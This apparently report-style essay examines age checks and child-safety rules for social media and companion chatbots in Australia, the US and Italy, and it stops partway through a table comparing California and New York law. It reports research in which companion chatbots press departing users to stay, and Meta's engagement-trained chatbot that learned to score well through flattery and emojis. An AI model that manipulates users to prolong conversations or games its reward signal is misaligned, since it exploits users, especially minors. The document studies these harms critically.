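In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law requiring platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not penalise minors or their parents. The government at first planned to exempt YouTube because of its educational videos, and rival platforms complained that this was unfair.

In June 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, advised against the exemption. She cited a survey in which young people named YouTube more often than any other platform as a place where they had seen harmful material. The government dropped the exemption the next month. YouTube argued that it was a video library rather than social media, and that signing minors out would make them less safe because its parental controls work only on accounts. YouTube Kids remained outside the rule.

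The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* reports that they had removed more than 310,000 others by March. Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

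These numbers make the rule look much more effective than it was. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety surveyed the same 803 young people aged 10 to 15 just before the rule and about three months after it. The table counts only accounts and platforms they had used in the previous four weeks.

| Ages 10 to 15 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
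| Used a covered platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Used YouTube | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Used YouTube Kids | 28.3% | 29.1% |

Australia has about two million people aged 10 to 15, so a fall of 10 percentage points means roughly 200,000 of them no longer had an account they used. Platforms had removed about 25 times that many accounts. Many of those must have been duplicates or unused accounts, and a teenager could lose accounts on several platforms and still have one on another.

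YouTube had the largest fall in accounts, but use of the site fell much less, and that smaller fall could be due to chance. Anyone can watch YouTube without signing in, so YouTube's warning about parental controls has some merit. A 12-year-old who now watches signed out loses any limits her parents had set on her account. Few young people moved to YouTube Kids.

### Why so many accounts survived

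eSafety asked the young people who still had accounts why they had been able to keep them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| A platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
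| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can hide what country a user is in | 7.4% |

On YouTube, 48.7% of those who still had accounts had never been asked to verify their age, a higher share than on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat or Facebook. A separate survey of 898 parents, eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions*, found the same main reason for accounts staying active. One parent in the larger survey said their daughter's accounts had stayed active even though she had given her real birth date when she signed up. Better facial age estimation would not have helped in that case, because the platform already had her correct age.

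Some platforms also used their checks badly. In its March compliance update, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator reported that some had let under-16s repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over. In the trial, a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing. If each attempt were independent, the chance of passing at least once in three tries would be

1 − 0.62³ ≈ 76%.

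The real figure is probably lower because repeated selfies of the same face are not independent, but different lighting or a different expression can change the age estimate.

In other surveys too, most under-16s kept using the platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study of 408 people aged 12 to 17, in which more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a market research survey that put continued access at 78%. Only 31% of the young people surveyed had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

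The government has responded by threatening the platforms. In October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026) reports that the government had doubled the maximum fine, to A$109.2 million, and given the commissioner power to demand documents and question employees. In November the High Court heard a challenge to the rule itself from a rights group and Reddit, which argue that it violates Australians' implied freedom of political communication, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

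The early surveys were therefore taken when platforms had only partly carried out the rule, and they can't show what would happen if every platform checked every account. eSafety is following the same families for two years.

One early side effect is that parents have become less aware of their children's social media use. Among parents whose 10- to 15-year-olds had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who did not know they had rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some parents may have assumed the ban had worked.

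### The Australian codes for chatbots

eSafety found no significant change in how often 10- to 15-year-olds used chatbots, which a ban on social media might push teenagers towards. Their daily use of messaging services did rise, from 40.5% to 52.3%.

The under-16 rule does not cover companion chatbots. Australia regulates them through industry codes drafted by trade associations. Once eSafety registers a code, it can enforce it with fines. Since 9 March 2026, the codes have required companies to prevent their chatbots from giving under-18s sexual material or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Where the risk is high, a company has to use age assurance instead of trusting a typed birth date. eSafety had already ordered Character.AI and three smaller companion companies in October 2025 to explain how they protected minors.

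The codes restrict what a chatbot may write to minors but don't bar minors from using it. A 15-year-old in Australia may not have an Instagram account, but she may use a chatbot that plays the role of her boyfriend, as long as it avoids the forbidden subjects. Because the codes deal mainly with kinds of material, they do little for a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot that never mentions sex or self-harm.

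Age checks tied to accounts miss teenagers who use a chatbot without signing in. Koh points out that Anthropic requires an account and disables accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, while people can use Google's Gemini without signing in.

### YouTube's age inference in the United States

YouTube began inferring the ages of US users on 13 August 2025, starting with a small share of them. Its "age estimation" software uses behaviour rather than faces. It considers what people search for and watch and how long they have had the account, regardless of the birth date they gave. James Beser, who had introduced the curated modes of YouTube Kids in 2018, said YouTube had already used the system in other countries, where it worked well.

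When the software classifies a user as under 18, YouTube stops showing them personalised advertising and age-restricted videos. It also turns on break and bedtime reminders and limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of video, such as those that idealise certain body types. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can reverse these changes with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie.

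Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the system. Adults who watch cartoons or *Minecraft* videos feared that the software would take them for teenagers. Some uploaders worried about losing income from personalised advertising. Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that adults would have to give YouTube more personal data to correct the company's mistake.

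YouTube does not appear to have published error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many adults it wrongly restricts or how many minors it misses. Regulators have started to ask for such figures. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states. ABC News reports that the settlement sets goals for how often the company may mistake minors for adults and requires regular outside audits of its age checks. The FTC's 2019 order on YouTube's "made for kids" label included no comparable requirements.

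Age inference also works poorly for YouTube's youngest viewers. The software infers age from an account's activity, but toddlers usually watch on a parent's account. If half of the viewing history is nursery rhymes, YouTube may restrict the parent's account, or it may treat the account as an adult's and leave the toddler unprotected. Chatbot companies have less of this problem with teenagers, who mostly write their own messages.

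### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika before most other regulators had paid attention to companion chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's San Francisco developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not block people who said they were minors, and the Garante found that some of the chatbot's replies were unsuitable for minors.

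In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that, at the time of the 2023 order, the company had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had also failed to identify a valid legal basis for using people's data, and its privacy notice was inadequate. The company had since added an age check, but the Garante found it deficient. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

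European data protection law requires a company to build suitable protections into a service from the start, so the case against Luka did not depend on proving that it knew any particular user was a minor. Not asking users' ages therefore gave Luka no defense. Under COPPA, a general-audience company that hadn't asked could have argued that it lacked actual knowledge.

European law also made the process slow. More than two years passed between the order and the fine, and the age check was still inadequate by then. The 2023 order probably did more than the fine to protect Italian minors, because it took effect at once.

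### What happens to the identity documents

Adults may have to prove their age to use a service freely, and somebody then holds the proof. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into the systems of a company that handled its customer support. The hackers may have obtained photos of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal against Discord's decisions about their age.

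The leak therefore came from the process for correcting mistakes. If all 45,000 adults wrongly flagged in the illustration above appealed with a passport or driving licence, the company would receive that many documents, even if its normal check was designed to keep no data. A more accurate check would reduce that number, and a stricter one would triple it.

Supporters of age checks reply that an app needs to check only whether a user is over the age limit. A bank or government agency that already has a person's age on record can put a digitally signed certificate on her phone. When an app checks whether she is over 18, the phone sends cryptographic proof that she is. The app does not receive her name or birth date, and in a well-designed system the bank or agency does not find out which app she uses. Facial age estimation can also run entirely on the phone, as two providers' systems did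 in the Australian trial.

This answers much of the privacy objection, particularly for companion chatbots, where a leak could connect a person's passport to sexual or suicidal conversations. But someone still has to check a document once, people without documents can't get a certificate, and a teenager can borrow an unlocked phone. Users must also trust companies to delete data as promised. One of the Australian trial's main findings was that some providers were preparing to keep more data than they needed in case regulators later asked for it.

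Inferring age from behaviour spares most users from showing identity documents, but it requires a chatbot company to analyse what they write, which may include things they have told nobody else. Using those messages for a new purpose can be harmful even though the company already stores them.

### Why detection is not protection

An age check only decides which version of a service a user gets. Character.AI and YouTube both failed tests by outsiders on accounts that already listed the user's age as under 18.

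If an age check finds a share *d* of minors, and the version for minors prevents a share *p* of the harmful replies they would otherwise get, the service prevents *d* × *p* of the harm, assuming that the minors it misses face the same risks as the others. For example, if the check finds 90% of minors and the safer version prevents 60% of harmful replies, the service prevents 54% of the harm. A check that finds 99% of minors raises this only to 59%, while a safer version that prevents 90% of harmful replies raises it to 81% with the original check.

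The minors whom a check misses may well face higher risks than other minors, since teenagers who give a false age often do so to get what the teen version blocks. Only safeguards that apply to every user can help them. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, told Koh that the safety filters for young people should be the default for everyone. Adults would lose little from some safeguards, such as a refusal to help someone hide an eating disorder. But others, such as a ban on romantic role-play, would remove what many adults pay a companion app for, and a company that wants to keep selling role-play to adults still has to find out which users are minors.

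## Companion chatbots tuned to keep users talking

A company that knows which users are minors still has to decide what to train its chatbot to do. YouTube built its recommender around watch time, and some chatbot companies have used similar measures, such as whether the user sends another message. Training for these measures could have a stronger effect in a chatbot, because it changes the replies themselves.

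### How Chai chose its replies

Chai is an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company changed these characters to keep users talking. The underlying model was tiny by today's standards, but few companies have published how such a change affected real users.

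The developers started with an open language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then needed examples of engaging replies. Paying people to rate them would have been slow, so the developers used the app's own records. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. A second, smaller model learned from millions of these examples to estimate

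*R* = P(the user keeps talking | the conversation so far and this reply).

Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four possible replies and the second model scored them. The app showed the user the highest-scoring reply and discarded the others.

Users could also press a button to get a different reply, so the developers trained another model to predict which replies users would keep. They tested three versions for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared each with a group that received unscored replies.

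| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have come back on day 30, the version with the best retention would have raised that to 13. The paper's abstract links this gain to conversations that were "up to 70%" longer, but that version lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

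The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention less than any other version did. A company can therefore bring users back without making each conversation much longer, which suits a business that depends on subscriptions.

Chai's measure has much the same flaw as watch time. A user may keep typing because she is enjoying herself, because she is annoyed, or because leaving feels rude. The scoring model counts all three as success. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether the users were better or worse off.

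### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta later did something similar on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement, which Meta measured in two ways. "Breadth" is the average share of days in the test period on which a user engaged with the characters, and "depth" is the total engagement per user who engaged at all.

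After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the current one for a week, usually giving each to 10% of users. Seven of the eight versions it tested this way increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. YouTube's engineers had considered a 0.80% gain on their own measure substantial. The measures differ, but the gap suggests Meta still had plenty of room to make its chatbots more engaging.

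Meta relied mainly on people's judgments. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, a model learned to predict their choices, and engineers trained the chatbot to produce replies that this model scored highly. Like Chai, they also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, but they used it only to help select training examples because they had found that a chatbot can exploit flaws in such signals. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learned to reward flattery.

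On conversations from real users, the scoring model rated Version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. Yet depth fell by 2.9%, and the replies were full of emojis. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well but engaged users less. Meta noticed because engagement fell. Its engagement tests would not have flagged a version that made lonely users more dependent, since those users would probably have talked more.

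The engineers also tracked other qualities, and each version had to pass safety tests before release. They counted the fall in "preachy" replies, from about 25% to under 18%, as progress. Most adults would agree, but a 14-year-old with an eating disorder may need roughly the kind of reply about skipping lunch that an adult would find preachy. The main results combine all users, so they do not show how teenagers responded.

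### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model wrote the user's side of the conversations, although the abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells". The model exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations on each app and judged whether the reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

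| App | Carried advertisements | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a wellness app | No | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. Most often, the chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other cases, they claimed to need the user, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user's arm.

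The audit cannot show that the companies trained their chatbots to do this. Users write many of the characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when someone leaves. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps even though it had published a method for keeping people talking. Still, a company could run the same 200 goodbyes on its own app in an afternoon and tell the model to accept them. A neutral reply would work a little like turning off autoplay, because both let the user stop at a natural point.

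In the three sets of conversations the researchers checked, 12% to 23% included a goodbye. If the same were true of the five commercial apps, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, so heavy users would see these replies more often.

The researchers then tested whether the replies kept people talking. They had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

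| The chatbot's reply | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

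The paper describes the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. That ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly stayed at all. The most effective reply added 82 seconds. It worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it did not depend on people having known the chatbot for long.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Chai's rule would count the reply that delayed such a user as engaging if she sent two polite messages before leaving, and a model trained on those labels would learn to favor such replies.

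Users' reactions would discourage a company from using the crudest tactics. People were much more likely to say they would quit when the chatbot described grabbing their arm or claimed to need them. But hinting that it had one more thing to say kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit, so a company that dropped whatever users complained about would probably keep that tactic.

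All the participants in these experiments were adults, with an average age of 42 in the first. Teenagers might find a clingy chatbot harder to leave than adults do, or they might find it ridiculous. The experiments also stopped after ten minutes, so they cannot show whether a manipulative goodbye brings anyone back the next day.

### Meta's rules on romance and on writing first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a project to train Meta's chatbots to message users first. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the stated aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Under the reported rules, a chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation that the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot was not supposed to send another. Meta said the feature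 let people continue conversations that interested them.

Apps have long sent notifications to bring people back, but a message from a chatbot can look like one from a friend. A girl who told a character on Monday about her history exam might get a message on Wednesday asking how it went. Some teenagers would welcome the message, which is why it could be so effective at bringing them back.

A month later Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could write. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, though they prohibited describing sexual acts to them. Meta confirmed that the document was real, but said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. Meta's engineers tracked romantic role-play as a category of use, so the company knew that people wanted it, but the rules do not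 prove that Meta permitted romance to increase engagement.

Meta then announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta* reports that the suspension also applied to users who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, which they can also treat as a companion.

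### What the August 2026 agreement covers

Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states limits how long teenagers can use its apps. Meta (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and be able to turn off autoplay. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a federal judge signed the main judgment on 26 August, giving Meta six months to make the changes.

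Neither Meta's list nor the one in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) includes chatbots. The agreement exempts direct messages from the time limit, the night block and the muting of notifications during school hours, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. People often talk to Meta's chatbots in the same apps they use for messaging, and it is unclear from the published summaries whether a chat with an AI counts as a direct message. If it does, a teenager who has used up her two hours could keep talking to the chatbot, and she could get notifications of its messages during school hours.

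The agreement has more independent oversight than most of YouTube's safeguards. An auditor with access to Meta's data, systems and staff will report to the states, and the courts can enforce the terms (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and families cannot sue it for breaking the agreement. New Mexico, which had already won a jury verdict against Meta, did not join. The state's attorney general considers the terms weaker than what New Mexico had secured on its own (Gioino, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

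Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of its settlement with state attorneys general only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that matching limits would also spare Meta a competitive disadvantage. A chatbot company would have the same worry if it made its characters less clingy and its competitors did not.

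Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expect states to put more pressure on chatbot companies. They quote Colorado's attorney general, who called chatbots "a comparable concern".

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect minors. Among other things, it asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

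The FTC does not appear to have published any results. They may take a while, since a similar study of social media and video companies, including YouTube, began in December 2020 and led to a report only in September 2024. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, but this seems to be a separate matter, since CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the subpoenas with concerns about the most advanced AI models.

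The inquiry could reveal what goals a chatbot was trained to pursue, which outsiders can only infer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tries to do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains how the chatbot responds to vulnerable users. But different rewards can lead to the same replies, so an inferred goal is weaker evidence than the company's own training records.

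### Dependence and benefit

The best evidence that companion chatbots help people comes from short experiments with adults. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one study, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers had built it on GPT-4 and had not trained it to prolong conversations, so people can apparently get this benefit without the kind of tuning Chai used.

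Most evidence of harm is correlational. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined Character.AI users and found that those who used chatbots more intensively in general reported higher well-being, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Unhappy people may seek out companion chatbots, the chatbots may make people unhappier, or both.

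Randomised trials can separate these explanations, but only for the factors that researchers assign at random. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is also a correlation.

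Interviews suggest that averages can mislead because chatbots may affect users differently. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, argues that a chatbot can intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reviews earlier interviews in which Replika users valued a listener who did not judge them, but notes that some users may put the chatbot before people they know. It warns that such accounts rely on memory and may miss long-term effects.

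Users can form real attachments to companion chatbots. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described something like grief. A safeguard that suddenly changes a companion's personality can therefore hurt people who are already attached to it, which is a reason to limit how much chatbots are tuned to keep users talking before those attachments form.

None of these studies measured whether companion chatbots make minors more dependent or less lonely over time. Randomly assigning 13-year-olds to a chatbot tuned to keep them talking would be unethical, but removing features is easier to justify. A company could turn off unprompted messages for half of its teenage users, chosen at random, and ask both groups about sleep, friends and loneliness for six months. Meta already runs randomised tests, so it would mostly need to add the questions. Under the August agreement, Meta will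 share data from consenting users with a new independent research foundation, which could study these effects if the data include conversations with AI.

### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

Each reply costs money and a subscriber's fee stays the same, so companion companies might want shorter conversations. Chai's experience partly supports this. Its developers kept generating four candidate replies, even though generating 16 lengthened conversations by about 14%. Generating 16 also quadrupled the computing cost and would have made users wait.

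Generating four candidate replies costs about four times as much as generating one, and Chai was willing to pay that to keep users. Subscription companies benefit when customers come back next month, even if they don't talk for longer today. In Chai's test, the model trained on which replies users kept raised retention by a quarter but lengthened conversations by less than 4%.

By a rough calculation, manipulating users could cost a company very little. The hypothetical subscriber described earlier pays $10 a month and receives replies that cost the company $3, or a twentieth of a cent each. In the Harvard experiment, hinting that there was one more thing to say led to about 3.4 extra messages. Using that tactic once a day would cost the company about five cents a month per subscriber. It would pay for itself if it persuaded about one subscriber in 140 to stay another month, though nobody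 has shown that it does.

Apps that show advertisements would also earn more the longer users talk. In the Harvard audit, 43% of replies to goodbyes were manipulative on the three apps with advertisements, compared with 29% on the two commercial apps without them. Five apps are too few to show that advertising caused the difference, especially since Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five.

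At Character.AI, an hour of chat cost roughly three times what it earned from advertisements. If computing costs fell by more than two thirds, or advertisers paid more than three times as much, each extra hour would be profitable, and the company would have the same reason as YouTube to oppose a daily limit. Companies can also make money from chats without showing advertisements in them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see elsewhere on its apps.

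OpenAI says it does not show advertisements to teenagers, which removes the direct advertising revenue from the time they spend chatting. This does not change how the company trains the model. ChatGPT for Teens has no model of its own, and if a company tunes a shared model on what keeps adults talking, teenagers use that tuned model too.

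## The 2026 chatbot laws of California and New York

California and New York have each passed a law on how chatbots may behave with minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S 9051 on 28 October. Neither law is limited to apps sold as companions, so both probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### California: find out users' ages or protect everyone

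GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the signed text of the California law, also called Adam's Law. A company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for minors. A company that checks ages and keeps minors out has to do little more than publish a description of its checks.

In an app, the check starts with a device signal based on the age entered when somebody set up the phone. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires a chatbot app to request this signal when the user downloads and opens the app. The app receives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the Act then treats the company as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. The company can't claim it didn't know, as it often could under COPPA.

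If a user visits through a web browser, the company may receive no age signal. It must then reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, the standard set by California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules for that law accept facial estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a typed birth date. Yet a 14-year-old who gave her age as 19 when setting up her phone could pass as an adult in the app, while the website would have to reject the same claim.

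A company can skip these checks at first if it gives every user the protections for minors, including the limits on memory and time. It may lift those limits only once it actually knows that a user is an adult. This might suit a homework helper, but a company that sells romantic role-play has to check ages.

### What minors get by default

From 1 July 2027, a company that admits minors must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It must also limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The rules on memory are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen a stored conversation as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

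The daily limit applies across all of a company's chatbots, so a teenager should not be able to reset it by starting a new chat, as was apparently possible with ChatGPT's break reminders. The teenager can still switch to another company's app.

The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. A chatbot should not express romantic interest in a minor, claim to have emotions or a special understanding of her, praise her excessively, or encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. It also should not discourage her from taking breaks, which would rule out many of the messages De Freitas and colleagues recorded, in which companion apps pressed users to stay after they said goodbye.

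Companies may not sell data they gather from minors through a chatbot. That rule comes too late for the Character.AI auction, and a court might still have to decide whether a transfer in bankruptcy counts as a sale.

### Crises, risk assessments and audits

A company must clearly refer a minor who writes about suicide to a crisis service. If it determines that the danger is credible and imminent, it must either alert a linked parent or give the minor a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988. A company whose parental alerts often fail, as ChatGPT's did in outside tests, could therefore comply by providing a working call button. The choice is justified because an alert can endanger a teenager with an abusive parent. If the company learns that a minor has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep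 the relevant records for at least three years.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. If it relies only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take reasonable measures against each risk it identifies. A company that looks less carefully will therefore identify fewer risks and have less to fix.

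Independent audits should make that harder. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. The company pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, and the lead auditor certifies the report under penalty of perjury. The public gets only a high-level summary. The law sets no maximum failure rate, so a company could have every required policy in place and still run a chatbot that often fails.

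Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Character.AI earned at most $5.3 million a month, or about $64 million a year, so it would have been exempt despite having 2.1 million minors' accounts.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 minors could cost a company $500 million. Minors who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings and the barred behaviour, but not over a poor risk assessment.

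### What changed from SB 243

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When a company knew that a user was a minor, it had to tell the user that the chatbot was an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. SB 1119 repeals these rules for minors but keeps SB 243's suicide protocol for all users.

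The repeal appears to leave a six-month gap. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the duty to determine ages, but most of the replacement rules don't start until July. In the meantime, companies will have to identify which users are minors but will have few duties that depend on the result.

Legislators also changed SB 1119 considerably before passing it, on the whole adding limits on what chatbots may do and giving outsiders fewer ways to check compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses a June version with yearly audits, access to audit data for researchers, and alerts to linked parents within 12 hours when a minor faced a substantial risk of harm. Another version, which CalMatters summarises, included a general duty not to expose minors to an "unreasonable risk" of harm. The signed law contains none of these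 provisions, but it bars more behaviour than the June version did, including romance and encouraging emotional reliance.

### New York: twelve barred features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the version Hochul signed, bars twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or drug abuse, producing sexually explicit material, or encouraging a minor to keep secrets and avoid professional help.

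Other restricted features account for much of what makes a chatbot a companion. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, give personal opinions, flatter her, or ask unprompted questions about her emotions. It also may not use health information or other personal matters that she shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The remaining restricted features are deceiving minors about being a machine, putting engagement ahead of safety, and any other imitation of companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

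The law avoids COPPA's loophole, even though it defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. A company may offer the barred features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so until then everyone gets the restricted chatbot. Users can establish that they are minors by saying so, but saying that they are adults is not enough. The company must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

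The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 65 days after Hochul signed it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not specify whether violations are counted by reply or by user. If they are counted by reply, 1,000 flattering replies could bring penalties of up to $25 million. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version that also let users sue for punitive damages. The signed law does not allow such suits.

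Several of the barred features are hard to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a chatbot that tells a student her essay has improved may be flattering her or assessing her work.

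New York's limit on memory could also make minors less safe because, unlike California's, it has no exception for information needed for a minor's safety. A cautious company might therefore build a system that cannot connect warning signs from different days, such as a minor giving away a guitar on Monday and writing a farewell letter on Thursday. The attorney general may be able to fix this through regulations.

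### One teenager under both laws

The table compares what the two laws would require, once both are fully in force, if a 15-year-old talked to a general chatbot every evening as she would to a friend.

| What happens | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the app on her own phone | The phone reports that she is 13 to 15 | She gets the restricted chatbot unless an age check shows she is an adult |
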